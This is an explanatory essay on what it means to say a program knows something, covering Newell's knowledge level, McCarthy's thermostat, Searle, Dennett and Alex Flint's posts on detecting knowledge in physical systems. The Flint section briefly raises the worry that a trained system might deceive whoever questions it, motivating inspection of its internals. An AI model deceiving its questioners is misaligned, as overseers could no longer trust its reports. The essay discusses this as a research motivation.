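# Saying that a program knows something, or fails because it does not

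## What is meant by a program's knowledge?

People who build artificial intelligence programs commonly describe them as knowing things. A programmer may say that a theorem prover rewrote a formula because it knows the distributive law, or that a table in a speech recogniser holds the knowledge of co-articulation effects, which are how neighbouring sounds alter one another in speech. A programmer may also say that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know about repetition of positions. (A player may claim a draw once the same position has come up three times.) These examples come from *The Knowledge Level* (1980), by Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University.

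Saying that a program knows something, or fails because it does not, is useful, though odd if taken literally. A colleague who hears that the chess program does not know about repetition can predict, without seeing its code, that it will fail to win from other winning positions in the same way, and can guess what sort of repair would help. The oddness shows in a printout of the theorem prover's whole memory, which would contain numbers, pointers and instructions, with nothing labelled "knowledge". Even a file that a programmer has named "knowledge base" is a data structure that does nothing until some procedure reads it.

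Newell presented his analysis in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Stanford in August 1980. Researchers at the time used "representation" almost as a technical term, for data structures and the operations that read and write them. They used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. Ron Brachman and Brian Smith had just sent a long questionnaire to people working on knowledge representation, and the roughly eighty replies showed no agreement on any substantive question. Newell proposed to derive a definition of knowledge from how researchers in the field worked. He expected his audience to protest that they had been thinking this way all along. The method is risky because a common usage can still be confused, and Newell acknowledged that he might have misread the field's practice.

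### Levels of description

Engineers can describe the same computer as a set of devices through which electrons move, as circuits with currents and voltages, or as logic that operates on bits. Programmers work at a higher level, which Newell called the symbol level. It describes a system by its data structures and the processes that use them. Each level has its own medium, components and laws of behaviour. People can work at one level without knowing the others, as most programmers do without knowing circuit theory, yet engineers can build everything at one level from parts of the level below.

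Newell hypothesised that one more level exists directly above the symbol level, and presented this as a scientific claim that could turn out to be wrong. At this knowledge level, the system is an agent, the medium it processes is knowledge, and a single principle governs its behaviour. A knowledge-level description includes what the system knows and wants, but not how it computes. Newell also held that the level is as real as the others, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose theory is otherwise close to Newell's, treated such levels as dependent on the observer.

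The agent has only a body, knowledge and goals. For simplicity, one can treat the body as the set of actions the agent can perform. The agent's knowledge is unlimited in quantity and has no particular arrangement, and the agent forgets none of it. A goal is a piece of knowledge about a state of affairs that the agent strives to bring about. The agent is deliberately this simple because, if the internal arrangement of its knowledge affected its behaviour, an observer would have to learn that arrangement before predicting anything.

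The principle of rationality connects the parts: an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. People use this principle every day. For example, a man waiting in a restaurant is puzzled that his friend hasn't come, because she knows where the restaurant is and said she would meet him there. He used the principle to predict that she would come.

As it stands, the principle leaves many choices open, and Newell added auxiliary rules. Write *S*(*G*) for the set of actions that the agent, given its knowledge, takes to lead to goal *G*. If the set has several members, all of them are equally acceptable, because the principle contains no notion of a best action. If the agent has two goals, it selects from the actions that serve both:

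*S*(*G*₁, *G*₂) = *S*(*G*₁) ∩ *S*(*G*₂)

A traveller who wants to reach the station and knows that the bus and the taxi both go there has two acceptable actions. If the traveller also wants to spend little, only the bus is acceptable. When no action serves both goals, the theorist has to add preferences between goals, and when outcomes are uncertain, something like a calculation of expected value. Decision theorists had already explored such additions, and Newell thought that they would never produce a rule for every case. He illustrated the point with a short story by Frank Stockton, in which a king forces his daughter's lover to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is the princess's beautiful rival, whom the lover would then marry. The princess has found out which is which and signals a door to him. A reader who knew everything she knows and wants still could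 not work out which door she chose. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because whole ranges of behaviour cannot be described at that level.

### Knowledge by ascription

An ascription is an observer's statement that a program knows, believes or wants something. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent that allows the observer to compute the agent's behaviour from the principle of rationality. He granted that this definition looks backward, even perverse. It describes knowledge entirely by what it does and leaves its physical make-up unspecified.

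An observer who can choose which knowledge and which goals to ascribe can explain the same behaviour in many ways. A friend who doesn't turn up for dinner may not know the way, or she may not want dinner. Newell answered that goals are fairly stable, so an observer can infer them from behaviour over time (human adults can sometimes just state them), and that the observer can also inspect the environment the agent's knowledge is about. These constraints rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. The problem is usually milder for programs, because a designer has often set their goals.

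The definition does not require knowledge to be true. Philosophers have traditionally distinguished knowledge from belief, summarized knowledge as "justified true belief", and worried about when anyone may be certain. Newell remarked that AI researchers assume all knowledge may be wrong and call it knowledge anyway, so a philosopher would say the field deals only with belief systems. In this usage, a chess program whose endgame table mistakenly lists a lost position as won knows that the position is won, and will play towards it.

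Newell drew a diagram of ascription in which an agent acts in an environment and an observer watches both. The observer ascribes knowledge *K* and goals *G* to the agent, applies the principle of rationality and predicts an action. If the agent behaves as the ascription implies, it contains a symbol system, *S*, whose data structures and processes compute the actions that *K* and *G* call for. The observer is also an agent. It knows *K*, the agent's goals and the available actions, and it knows that the agent has *K*. But the observer too has only a symbol system, *S′*, which computes what anyone with *K* and *G* would do. The observer can predict the action and the agent can perform it, although neither contains a physical thing that is the knowledge.

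The observer can do this without a theory of *S*, by adopting the agent's goals, looking at the environment they share, and working out what to do, then treating the result as a prediction instead of acting on it. Newell thought this explained why people talk so readily about a system's knowledge, long before they have any idea what goes on inside it.

Each item at the knowledge level does have something that answers to it in the symbol system, though the match is loose:

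| Knowledge level | Symbol level |
|---|---|
| Agent | The whole symbol system |
| Actions | Symbol systems with links to sensors and effectors |
| Knowledge | Data structures together with the processes that extract knowledge from them |
| Goals | More data structures and processes of the same kind |
| Principle of rationality | The whole process of problem solving |

Newell refused to call *S* the knowledge because knowledge, as he understood it, has no fixed size. A chess player who wants to win could use an open-ended list of facts about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so if the bishop moved, and whether some pin would free the rook. We can picture the player's knowledge as a table that pairs every situation and goal with an action that serves the goal, but the table would be infinite, so no memory could store it. The player has a finite structure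 and processes that generate entries as needed.

One objection is that the player is finite too, so the list must stop somewhere. Newell replied that only somebody with a model of the player's processing could say where, and an observer at the knowledge level has no such model. He therefore showed only that no stored structure by itself amounts to the knowledge as the observer describes it. How much of *K* an engineer could trace to particular parts of *S* remains open.

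### Potential and access

Newell called knowledge a potential for generating action. For example, a person who knows arithmetic can add columns of figures that nobody has yet written down. The knowledge covers all those sums, though the person will perform very few of them. Newell compared this notion with competence, the term the linguist Noam Chomsky had used in place of "knowledge of language".

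Newell set no limit on how far the potential reaches. If an observer says that an agent knows the logical sentences *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ, the observer is also ascribing to it knowledge of everything that follows from *L*₁ ∧ … ∧ *L*ₙ. It is hard to see what else he could have held, because a description that omits processing cannot separate the consequences an agent has drawn from those it has not. Newell conceded that no human knows all the consequences of a set of axioms. He treated the knowledge level as an approximation, poor at predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up but good at predicting that they will find their own bedroom.

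Which knowledge the agent can actually access depends on the symbol level. Extracting knowledge from a data structure in a form that can select actions takes computation. Newell summed this up as "representation = knowledge + access". A representation encodes a body of knowledge and also determines how much computation it takes to deliver each part of it.

Newell mentioned a puzzle that had led colleagues to credit representation with almost magical powers, and it illustrates the equation. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that represents the task as ways of laying dominoes has to search an enormous number of layouts to establish this. A program that counts colours can establish it at once, because every domino covers one square of each colour, and removing two corners of the same colour leaves 32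 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The impossibility follows from the rules of the puzzle under either representation, so on Newell's account both programs know it and differ only in access.

How much work it takes to access knowledge also depends on how deeply a designer builds it in. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, described a range from sentences of logic, which are slow to act on but keep their meaning in many contexts, to information built into hardware, which is fast but tied to one context. He noted that a ball player's habit of watching the ball is part of his "program", and that the player also has it as a sentence so that he can pass on the advice. As Kirsh (1991) pointed out in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, someone can therefore specify the knowledge behind a skill without claiming that the skilled system contains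 explicit statements of it.

Kirsh also set out the opposing view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that knowledge-level theories were too often about fictions. Brooks expected carefully tuned control systems, connected in simple and often ad hoc ways, to produce most intelligent behaviour without concepts or stored statements. Newell's definition does not require stored statements, since it counts a robot as having knowledge to the extent that the principle of rationality predicts what it does. Brooks's objection about engineering is harder to answer. If builders can get the behaviour without first working out what the robot would need to know, a description of its knowledge may be no use to them even when one is available.

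### The knowledge required and the processing that applies it

Distinguishing the two levels also separates two things a program needs. One is the knowledge that a problem requires, and the other is processing, the computation that applies stored knowledge to an action and takes time and memory. Newell classified research by this distinction. He counted MYCIN, a medical consultation program by Edward Shortliffe, as mainly a contribution of knowledge, because it captured what medical experts know and used a well-understood method of reasoning backwards from a goal. He counted Hans Berliner's improvement to his backgammon program as a contribution to processing. Berliner had found that the program judged positions badly where its scoring function, pieced together from many local ones, jumped in value, and he reduced the effect of the jumps. The program then played far better, but Newell judged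 that the change added nothing to anyone's formulation of knowledge about backgammon.

The distinction yields a definition of intelligence. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) call a system intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, one that brings everything it knows to bear on its goals. Perfect intelligence would require freedom from all internal resource limits. By this definition, a system that knew very little but always used all of it would be perfectly intelligent. They describe the definition as straightforward "though not uncontroversial", and it differs greatly from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

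Newell acknowledged a forerunner in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), which divides intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. To isolate the epistemological part, McCarthy and Hayes imagined the Missouri program, named for the state's motto, "Show me". An experimenter supplies a proof that a strategy will work, and the program checks each step. If the proof establishes that the program ought to do something, the program does it. Because the experimenter, not the program, finds the strategy and the proof, the program's own contribution is the stock of facts that makes the proof possible.

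McCarthy and Hayes also introduced the terms "epistemologically adequate" and "heuristically adequate", but with meanings that do not quite match this division. They called a representation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. A description of the world as particles and forces fails this test, because nobody can use it to state that John is at home. They tentatively called a representation heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning a solver actually goes through.

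Eight years later, McCarthy gave a version closer to Newell's separation. He imagined a robot whose inputs become sentences in a database and which produces an output whenever a sentence calling for it appears there. Further sentences are added only as logical consequences of those already present. The robot's theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by the deductions the theory allows. It is heuristically inadequate if some program could, but none could at a reasonable speed. McCarthy judged most formalisms of the day to be epistemologically inadequate for general intelligence, so faster machines would not have helped. He stated his test for theories in logic, whereas Newell admitted any data structure with processes to use it. Newell once suggested to McCarthy in public that logic was for analysing knowledge, not for intelligent agents to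 reason with, and McCarthy flatly denied it.

Researchers still describe systems at more than one level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose top level is the problem that a system solves and the ideal solution to it, with algorithms and physical realisation below. Marr's top level starts from the problem, whereas Newell's starts from what the system knows. It serves a similar purpose, though, since departures from the ideal solution show where a theorist has to study the lower levels. The paper reports an experiment by R. Thomas McCoy and others on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written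 text. These scores do not settle whether GPT-4 knows how to count. Someone who thought it did would have predicted similar scores for both numbers, while someone who thought it did not could attribute the 97 per cent to a bias towards round numbers.

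## What does a designer claim in saying "the program knows K" or "this table holds K"?

Newell's definition attributes knowledge to a whole agent without mentioning its parts. When programmers say that a program knows something, they usually have a part in mind, such as a rule or a table. Near the end of his address, Newell examined such statements and found that people who make them are claiming more than how the program will behave. Below, K is a piece of knowledge and A is the action that K would lead the program to choose.

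### Explaining an action

"The theorem prover knows the distributive law" typically explains something the program has just done. Suppose a colleague asks why the prover rewrote *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *ac*. According to Newell, the speaker means that the program contains a structure they view as holding K, here the distributive law, and that this structure helped to select the rewriting in the way the principle of rationality describes. The prover had a goal, K implied that the rewriting would serve it, and the program selected it on that basis.

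This is a claim about causes, so it can be false even when K is in the program. Suppose the prover's list of rules includes the distributive law, but a separate routine multiplied out every bracket before the program consulted the list. Then the rule on the list played no part in A. The speaker could say that the routine also holds the law, but that would be a new explanation about a different structure.

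The structure must also affect the action through its content. If the stored rule were so long that loading it used up the memory, the prover might fall back on a default step that happened to be the same rewriting. The rule would have caused A, but so would any other rule of that length. Newell's account excludes this case because it requires the encoding of K to bear on the goal that A serves.

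A programmer can test such an explanation by replacing the rule with a false one of the same length, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *bc*, and running the prover again. If the prover now makes the corresponding mistake, it was using the rule. If it still takes the correct step, the result is harder to interpret, because a checking routine may have rejected the false rule and used a backup.

### Describing a table before anything can use it

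People say "this table holds the knowledge of co-articulation effects" while still designing a program. Co-articulation happens because speakers start forming the next sound before finishing the current one. Most English speakers round their lips for the vowel of "soon" while still making the *s*, so the hiss has a lower pitch than in "seen". A speech recogniser that expects a single pattern for *s* will make mistakes. A designer can measure such effects and record them in a table with a row for each sound and a column for each neighbouring sound, where each entry describes the change.

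According to Newell, a designer who says "this table holds K" implies that some process could take the table as input and select actions about which one could say, "the program did A because it knew K." The designer may not have this process yet, and believes only that someone can find it. Even if the process turns out to need too much time or memory to be useful, on Newell's account the table still holds K.

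The designer's claim would be true if any of several different processes used the co-articulation table. One might start from the guess that a word is "soon", predict how the *s* should sound, and compare the prediction with the recording. Another might detect a low-pitched hiss and raise the estimated probability that a rounded vowel comes next. A third might work through every possible sequence of sounds, though this would be hopelessly slow.

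Newell's example of this way of working was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that Lee Erman, Victor Lesser and colleagues built at Carnegie-Mellon in the 1970s. It consisted of modules called knowledge sources, each covering one body of knowledge. These ran concurrently and cooperated through the blackboard, a shared working memory that represented the current state of the task. Designers could start with knowledge in the abstract (syntax, the sound patterns of the language, co-articulation) and then devise representations and processes for it. Newell called the idea "seductive" because such a system seems close to one that operates on knowledge alone.

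This way of talking lets a team divide its work before the algorithms exist. A phonetician can fill in the co-articulation table while a linguist lists which word sequences are grammatical and a programmer experiments with search methods. They have to agree on what each module should know and on the form of the guesses it posts to the blackboard, but they can decide later how it works inside. Newell thought this was one of the main uses of the notion of knowledge, since it lets people discuss what a program could do before they know how to make it do it.

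Describing a module by its knowledge treats it as a small intelligent agent. Designers eventually have to replace that description with data structures and processes, because otherwise they have merely hidden the intelligence inside a part. Newell thought the description could be a good approximation for a very simple module, because the designer controls its goals and surroundings. A co-articulation module, for example, has one narrow job and deals only with the blackboard.

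People may mistake such claims for progress reports. Each one means only that a process could use one table, given unlimited time. A team could be right about all its tables and still have no recogniser that keeps up with speech, or find that the modules' guesses do not combine into sentences.

The explanatory saying is therefore about a cause that operated on a particular occasion, while the design-time saying is about a process that could exist. If a structure has helped to select A because of K, then a process that can use that structure exists, so the explanatory saying implies the design-time one. The reverse does not hold, because a table can hold K before anyone has written a program to use it.

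Explanations and design-time claims also require different evidence to refute. One good experiment can refute an explanation, but repeated failures to write an extraction process don't refute the design-time claim that the table holds K, because a later attempt might succeed. A critic has to show that the table lacks a distinction that K requires. For example, if *s* changes in different ways before two vowels and the table has the same entry for both, no process can recover the difference from the table.

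Researchers disagreed over a claim of this sort in the 1970s. Roger Schank represented the meaning of sentences with diagrams, called conceptual dependency structures, built from elementary acts and causal links. Pat Hayes reproduced one of these diagrams, classified it as "pretend-it's-English", and argued that there was no effective way to know what it meant. Newell replied that the diagrams rested on a simple causal model of states, objects and actors, and that mapping sentences into this model captured much of their meaning.

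Newell recalled that many researchers had considered the meaning of the diagrams undefined until a program could produce them from sentences. That program, Margie, used mostly familiar techniques. Newell concluded from this that the contribution had been in the model all along, and he counted the program's paraphrases and inferences as evidence for the model. But Margie used both the diagrams and its own routines to produce its output, so we cannot tell from the output alone how much of the knowledge was in the diagrams.

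### When the process supplies K

Suppose a ten-by-ten grid should contain *i* × *j* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*, but every cell is empty. A process looks up 7 × 8, finds nothing, adds up seven eights and prints 56. It takes the grid as input and gives the right answers. If any process may be used to read the grid, the blank grid "holds" the multiplication facts, and so does anything else that the process can read and then ignore.

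There is no paradox about the program as a whole, which does know that 7 × 8 is 56, since Newell counted processes as well as data structures. He also remarked that processing "cannot go beyond the knowledge given", but this limits what the grid and the process can deliver together. The difficulty comes from giving the credit to one part, "this table", while setting no limit on what the other part may contribute. (Researchers who train a small network, called a probe, to read facts out of a larger one have the same worry about what the probe has learnt for itself.)

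An obvious remedy is to require that the process not contain K. Yet deciding whether a process contains K is as hard as deciding whether a table does, because code is also a data structure that needs something to run it. Newell's view that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows makes the requirement harder still to apply. The adding routine has no list of products, but the rule that multiplication is repeated addition implies them all. In practice, a designer can run the process with a blank table. Write *P*(*T*, *q*) for the answer that process *P* gives to question *q* using table *T*:

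*P*_lookup(*T*, *q*) = the entry in *T* for *q*

*P*_add(*T*, *q*) = the correct product, whatever *T* contains

Lookup returns nothing from the blank grid, whereas the adding routine is still right every time, so the grid contributed nothing to its answers.

A designer could also require that the same process deliver different knowledge from different tables. If the grid is filled with sums, lookup will print sums. If each cell can contain any whole number from 1 to 100, there are 100¹⁰⁰ ways to fill the grid, and lookup can deliver every one of them. The adding routine can deliver only products. Processes can also meet the requirement to a degree between these two. For example, a process with products and sums both built in could read a single binary digit and print products for 0 and sums for 1. That digit determines whether the program multiplies, but it supplies only one bit, whereas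 specifying one filled grid takes about 664 bits.

Finally, changing the table should change the program's action in a way that fits the change. If someone changes the entry for 7 × 8 to 54, lookup prints 54, while the adding routine still prints 56. Just any change in behavior is not enough, because a routine that computed every product itself but crashed on finding an odd number in the grid could also behave differently after an edit. An unchanged answer is not always evidence against the claim that the table holds the products, since a program may keep a second copy and use it to correct the first.

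These restrictions exclude the blank grid but still admit a strange case. Write the multiplication table in binary, with seven digits for each product and 700 in all, and call this string *K*. Toss a coin 700 times to make a random string *R*, then form a key

*B* = *R* ⊕ *K*

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two digits differ and 0 wherever they agree. A process that contains *B* can recover the products, because *R* ⊕ *B* = *K*. With a blank table, a string of zeros, it prints nonsense, since *B* alone is as random as *R*. With other strings in place of *R* it can deliver any other table of that size, and changing a digit of *R* changes the matching digit of a product. The coin tosses therefore pass every restriction, although nobody put multiplication into them.

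The trick works because somebody used *K* to make the key. If somebody had chosen the key first and then used it to encipher the multiplication table, the resulting string would hold the products as any encrypted file holds its contents. We could therefore require designers to choose the process without reference to *K*, or require the process to be much shorter than *K*, which would exclude a 700-digit key. Teams usually meet the first condition without thinking about it, because they agree on a format, write code that reads it, and fill in the entries separately.

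Designers can still overestimate how much a table holds, because they read it themselves. Under Newell's rule for observers, ascribing the knowledge associated with a structure means ascribing whatever the observer can know from it. A phonetician uses years of training to interpret the entry "rounded", while the program gets a string of seven letters. Newell therefore held that AI scientists could study natural-language text but could not yet use it as a tool, because nobody had spelled out the procedures by which people get knowledge from it.

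Language models can now take a page of a phonetics textbook as input and answer questions from it. But a model may have learnt those facts in training, and would then answer equally well if the page were blank. We can apply the multiplication test again by altering the page and checking whether the answers change to match.

### Looking for knowledge without a designer

In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Alex Flint asked what it would mean in terms of physics to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system. He did not want to assume in advance which parts of the system were agents or computers. He explained his reasons in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). Training can produce systems whose workings nobody designed, and a robot vacuum cleaner, for example,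 might come to know a great deal about the people in its house. Questioning such a system is no use if it might deceive the questioner, so Flint hoped to find out what it knows by examining its internals.

He tried four definitions and rejected them all. Physical resemblance between a region and its surroundings fails because a map in computer memory looks nothing like a coast. His next candidate was mutual information, the amount by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

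*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*)

Here *H*, the entropy, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. A computer that finds an object with a camera and stores its position gains mutual information with its surroundings. But the light also strikes the computer's case and leaves microscopic traces there. By this measure, even a rock orbiting the Earth gains an enormous amount of information about human affairs from the photons that hit it.

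Flint then counted only information in digital states, such as the high and low charges in a memory cell, which can be predicted from one another without finer physical detail. This excludes the rock, but it ranks a person who has forgotten the observations and kept a useful model of the world below a device that records everything. Any measure based on mutual information has this problem, because processing stored data cannot increase its mutual information with the world, and so turning a recording into a model never counts as a gain.

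A commenter on Flint's *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021) found another fault in the digital measure. A computer's physical state fixes its digital state, so the mutual information between them is the entropy of the digital state, which does not show whether the computer has learnt anything about itself. Flint had thought the measure solved the problem of self-knowledge, but he conceded that it did not.

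Flint's last definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), measures knowledge by its effect on action. He imagined a go-kart whose computer sees a right turn ahead and plans for it. If an experimenter could freeze the world and swap in a left turn, the kart would handle it worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, and the drop in performance would measure what the kart had learnt. A kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do equally well either way, so it would score lower than the planner even if it recorded all its sensor readings. The test may also pick up things other than knowledge, since a kart whose tyres got wet on the first track would do worse after the swap without having learnt anything.

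Flint gave up this definition because of a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. The crew seemed to him to have been accumulating knowledge, even though no action ever depended on it. Newell's two sayings can account for this. We can't use the chart to explain anything anyone did, but it held knowledge of the coast in the design-time sense, because a navigator could have steered by it. Flint's own purpose also calls for the design-time sense, since he told one commenter that a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology would concern him whether or not it acted on the model.

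Unfortunately, under the design-time sense, the rock again counts as holding knowledge. A process that could reconstruct human affairs from the rock's electrons would not need to contain the answers, and it would give different reports for rocks with different histories. The rock would therefore pass the tests that the blank grid failed. The commenter duck_master accepted this conclusion and defended mutual information as basically the right definition, adding that the rock holds less when we describe it only by its large-scale features. Another commenter asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. duck_master answered that it could not be absent altogether, though knowledge of a particular fact could be.

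Flint replied that he wanted a notion of information that was ready for action. When duck_master suggested that a sufficiently simple representation would provide this, Flint countered that marks carved in wood to record the moon's path over many nights are simpler than a PDF of a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, but do not equip a reader to act in the same way.

Chris_Leong, another commenter, argued that a collection of particles represents something only under an interpretation, and suggested a measure that accounts for how complex the decoder must be. Limiting the decoder's length would exclude the coin tosses with their 700-digit key, but it might not exclude the rock, since a short program can run for an impossibly long time. To exclude the rock, we would probably have to count the computation needed for extraction. Newell deliberately left this out of the design-time claim, but later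 measures of usable information include it.

Charlie Steiner, replying to Flint, thought that we say the sunken chart holds knowledge because we expect the agents around us to be able to read maps. To identify what a chart holds, we would therefore need a model of who might read it. A design team can at least describe the intended reader of its table by stating what kind of process will use it and roughly how long that process may take.

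## Is the knowledge a fact about the program or a way of describing it?

If what a chart holds depends on who might read it, what a program knows may depend on who is describing it. Two engineers could then disagree about whether a program lacks K only because they described it differently, and no test of the program would settle their disagreement. Researchers have argued about this since the 1970s, first about thermostats and more recently about language models.

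### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that it is legitimate to say a machine believes, knows or wants something when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or work out how to repair or improve it. McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities was most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

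McCarthy tried this out on a thermostat, partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. *B*(*s*, *p*) means that the machine believes sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. The simplest *B* for the thermostat has one sentence for a room that is too cold, one for a room that is too hot and one for a room that is OK, and matches each to the expected state. McCarthy also ascribed one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He also did not claim that it understands the concept "too cold", because the sentence and its structure belong to the observer's language.

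McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. But the same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, which a description of any one mechanism would not cover. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because a repairer who thinks of it that way will look for the fault beyond the thermostat.

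When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both hypotheses were wrong. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. Still, each hypothesis had given him a particular part to check.

Ascribing beliefs to a program is more useful when the program is complicated. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If the system refuses to run a user's program, it may believe that he doesn't want to run it, has just run it, or has used up his quota. A maintainer who did not write the system can often test these guesses with surprisingly little understanding of how it works inside.

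Someone with a complete listing of the program could in principle simulate it without mentioning beliefs, but McCarthy replied that the program's current state is usually hard to observe, that a simulation might be a billion times too slow, and that no finite number of simulations yields a general statement about what the program does. He imagined robots living inside Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The robots could know all the physics of their world and how it began, but they still could not predict one another by simulation, because the simulation would always run slower than the world. McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove it.

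### Searle's objection

All of this is better evidence that ascriptions are useful than that they are true. The philosopher John Searle attacked the thermostat example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. He accepted that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, but explained this as a metaphor that comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

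Searle's objection bears on McCarthy's condition of legitimacy. If I tell you that your aunt believes the room is too cold, you can expect her to fetch a jumper, ask who left the window open, or change her mind when she sees the thermometer. If I say the same of the thermostat, you can expect none of this, so it is doubtful that the sentence expresses the same information about both.

McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities to machines one at a time, and said he would not answer anyone who claimed that a machine must also do X before it can have any. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he argued that leaving out the simplest cases is like starting the number system at two because you can't count nothing and don't need to count a single thing. Mathematicians found that the system makes better sense with zero and one included. He also pointed out that someone who says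 "the dog wants to go out" is not claiming that the dog can think the words "I want to go out". He approved of an electric blanket's instructions, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold.

The comparison with numbers is good but incomplete. Zero belongs with the other numbers because it obeys the same laws of arithmetic, and Searle could fairly ask what laws thermostats and people both obey. McCarthy, Dennett and Newell all gave roughly the same answer, that both do what they believe will achieve their goals.

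### Dennett's stance and Newell's level

Dennett built his theory on three stances from which an observer can predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how most of us predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent. *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* (Young and West, 2018) quotes his instructions for using this last stance. The observer works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For Dennett, being a believer is nothing more than being a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

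Dennett denied that beliefs exist only in the mind of whoever is doing the predicting. He thought an observer has to take the intentional stance to see certain patterns in people's behavior, but does not create those patterns. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined Martians who can predict people from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order some shares and correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. Dennett argued that they have still missed a real pattern in the world if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

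Newell thought he and Dennett were describing exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality had the same role in both theories. He also credited Dennett with dropping the doctrine, going back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, that an unbridgeable gap separates the mental from the physical. But he insisted that computer system levels, unlike Dennett's stances, "really exist, as much as anything exists".

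Newell's argument that the knowledge level is real begins with the lower levels. We can consider only the mass of any object and ignore its colour and shape, so describing things by their mass is optional and always possible. But most arbitrary arrangements of electronic parts do not behave as logic gates, so having a logic-level description is a fact about a circuit. Engineers also cannot add levels between the existing ones whenever they like, because it may be physically impossible to build systems that behave in the required way. Newell claimed that the knowledge level is real in the same sense. The claim would be, in his words, "dead wrong" if the principle of rationality turned out to predict hardly anything about the systems to which people apply it.

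Knowledge is less like the familiar levels of description, such as logic circuits, than this suggests. Newell listed four features that the familiar levels share: a description at one level completely determines the system's behaviour, the behaviour results from the local effects of components, its variety comes from how those components are put together, and the medium consists of passive physical states. By his own account, the knowledge level has none of them. He called these differences surprises that would stretch the notion of a level without breaking it.

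Newell also held that levels come with technologies, meaning that engineers can build a system to a specification by routine means. A chip designer can do this with a logic diagram. Nobody in 1980 could do it with a list of what an agent should know and want, and Newell described the prospect of building rational systems this way as "still mostly hope". There was not yet evidence, then, that the knowledge level met this one of his criteria for a real level.

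Andrew Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level – A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years*, noted that Newell repeated his claim a decade later, and complained that Newell had never justified it. Basden also saw a difficulty in neural networks, which can give meaningful results at the knowledge level although they seem to have no symbol level underneath. In Newell's scheme, each level is made from the one directly below, so either these networks contain something that counts as a symbol system or the scheme needs changing.

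Young and West defend Newell by reading him as a pragmatist, who ties the reality of a general concept to its practical effects. On this reading, the knowledge level is real wherever the right conditions hold and the predictions work. This makes Newell's claim easier to defend, but it also removes much of his disagreement with Dennett, who would say something similar about the stockbroker. On either view, an observer who ascribes rationality to a system can be wrong, because the system may not behave as predicted. It is less clear what either view implies when two different ascriptions predict the same behaviour.

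### Garfield and the refrigerator

In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Thomas Dietterich describes ascribing knowledge as applying the principle of rationality in reverse. The observer sees what an agent does and credits it with whatever knowledge and goals would make that rational. In his example, Garfield, the cartoon cat, walks to the refrigerator, opens it, takes out lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and consumes them all. Presumably he is hungry and knows that refrigerators contain food. But he might also want to weigh as much as possible, in which case he would eat whether or not he was hungry. Or he might believe that the refrigerator is about to explode and that he can prevent this only by consuming its contents.

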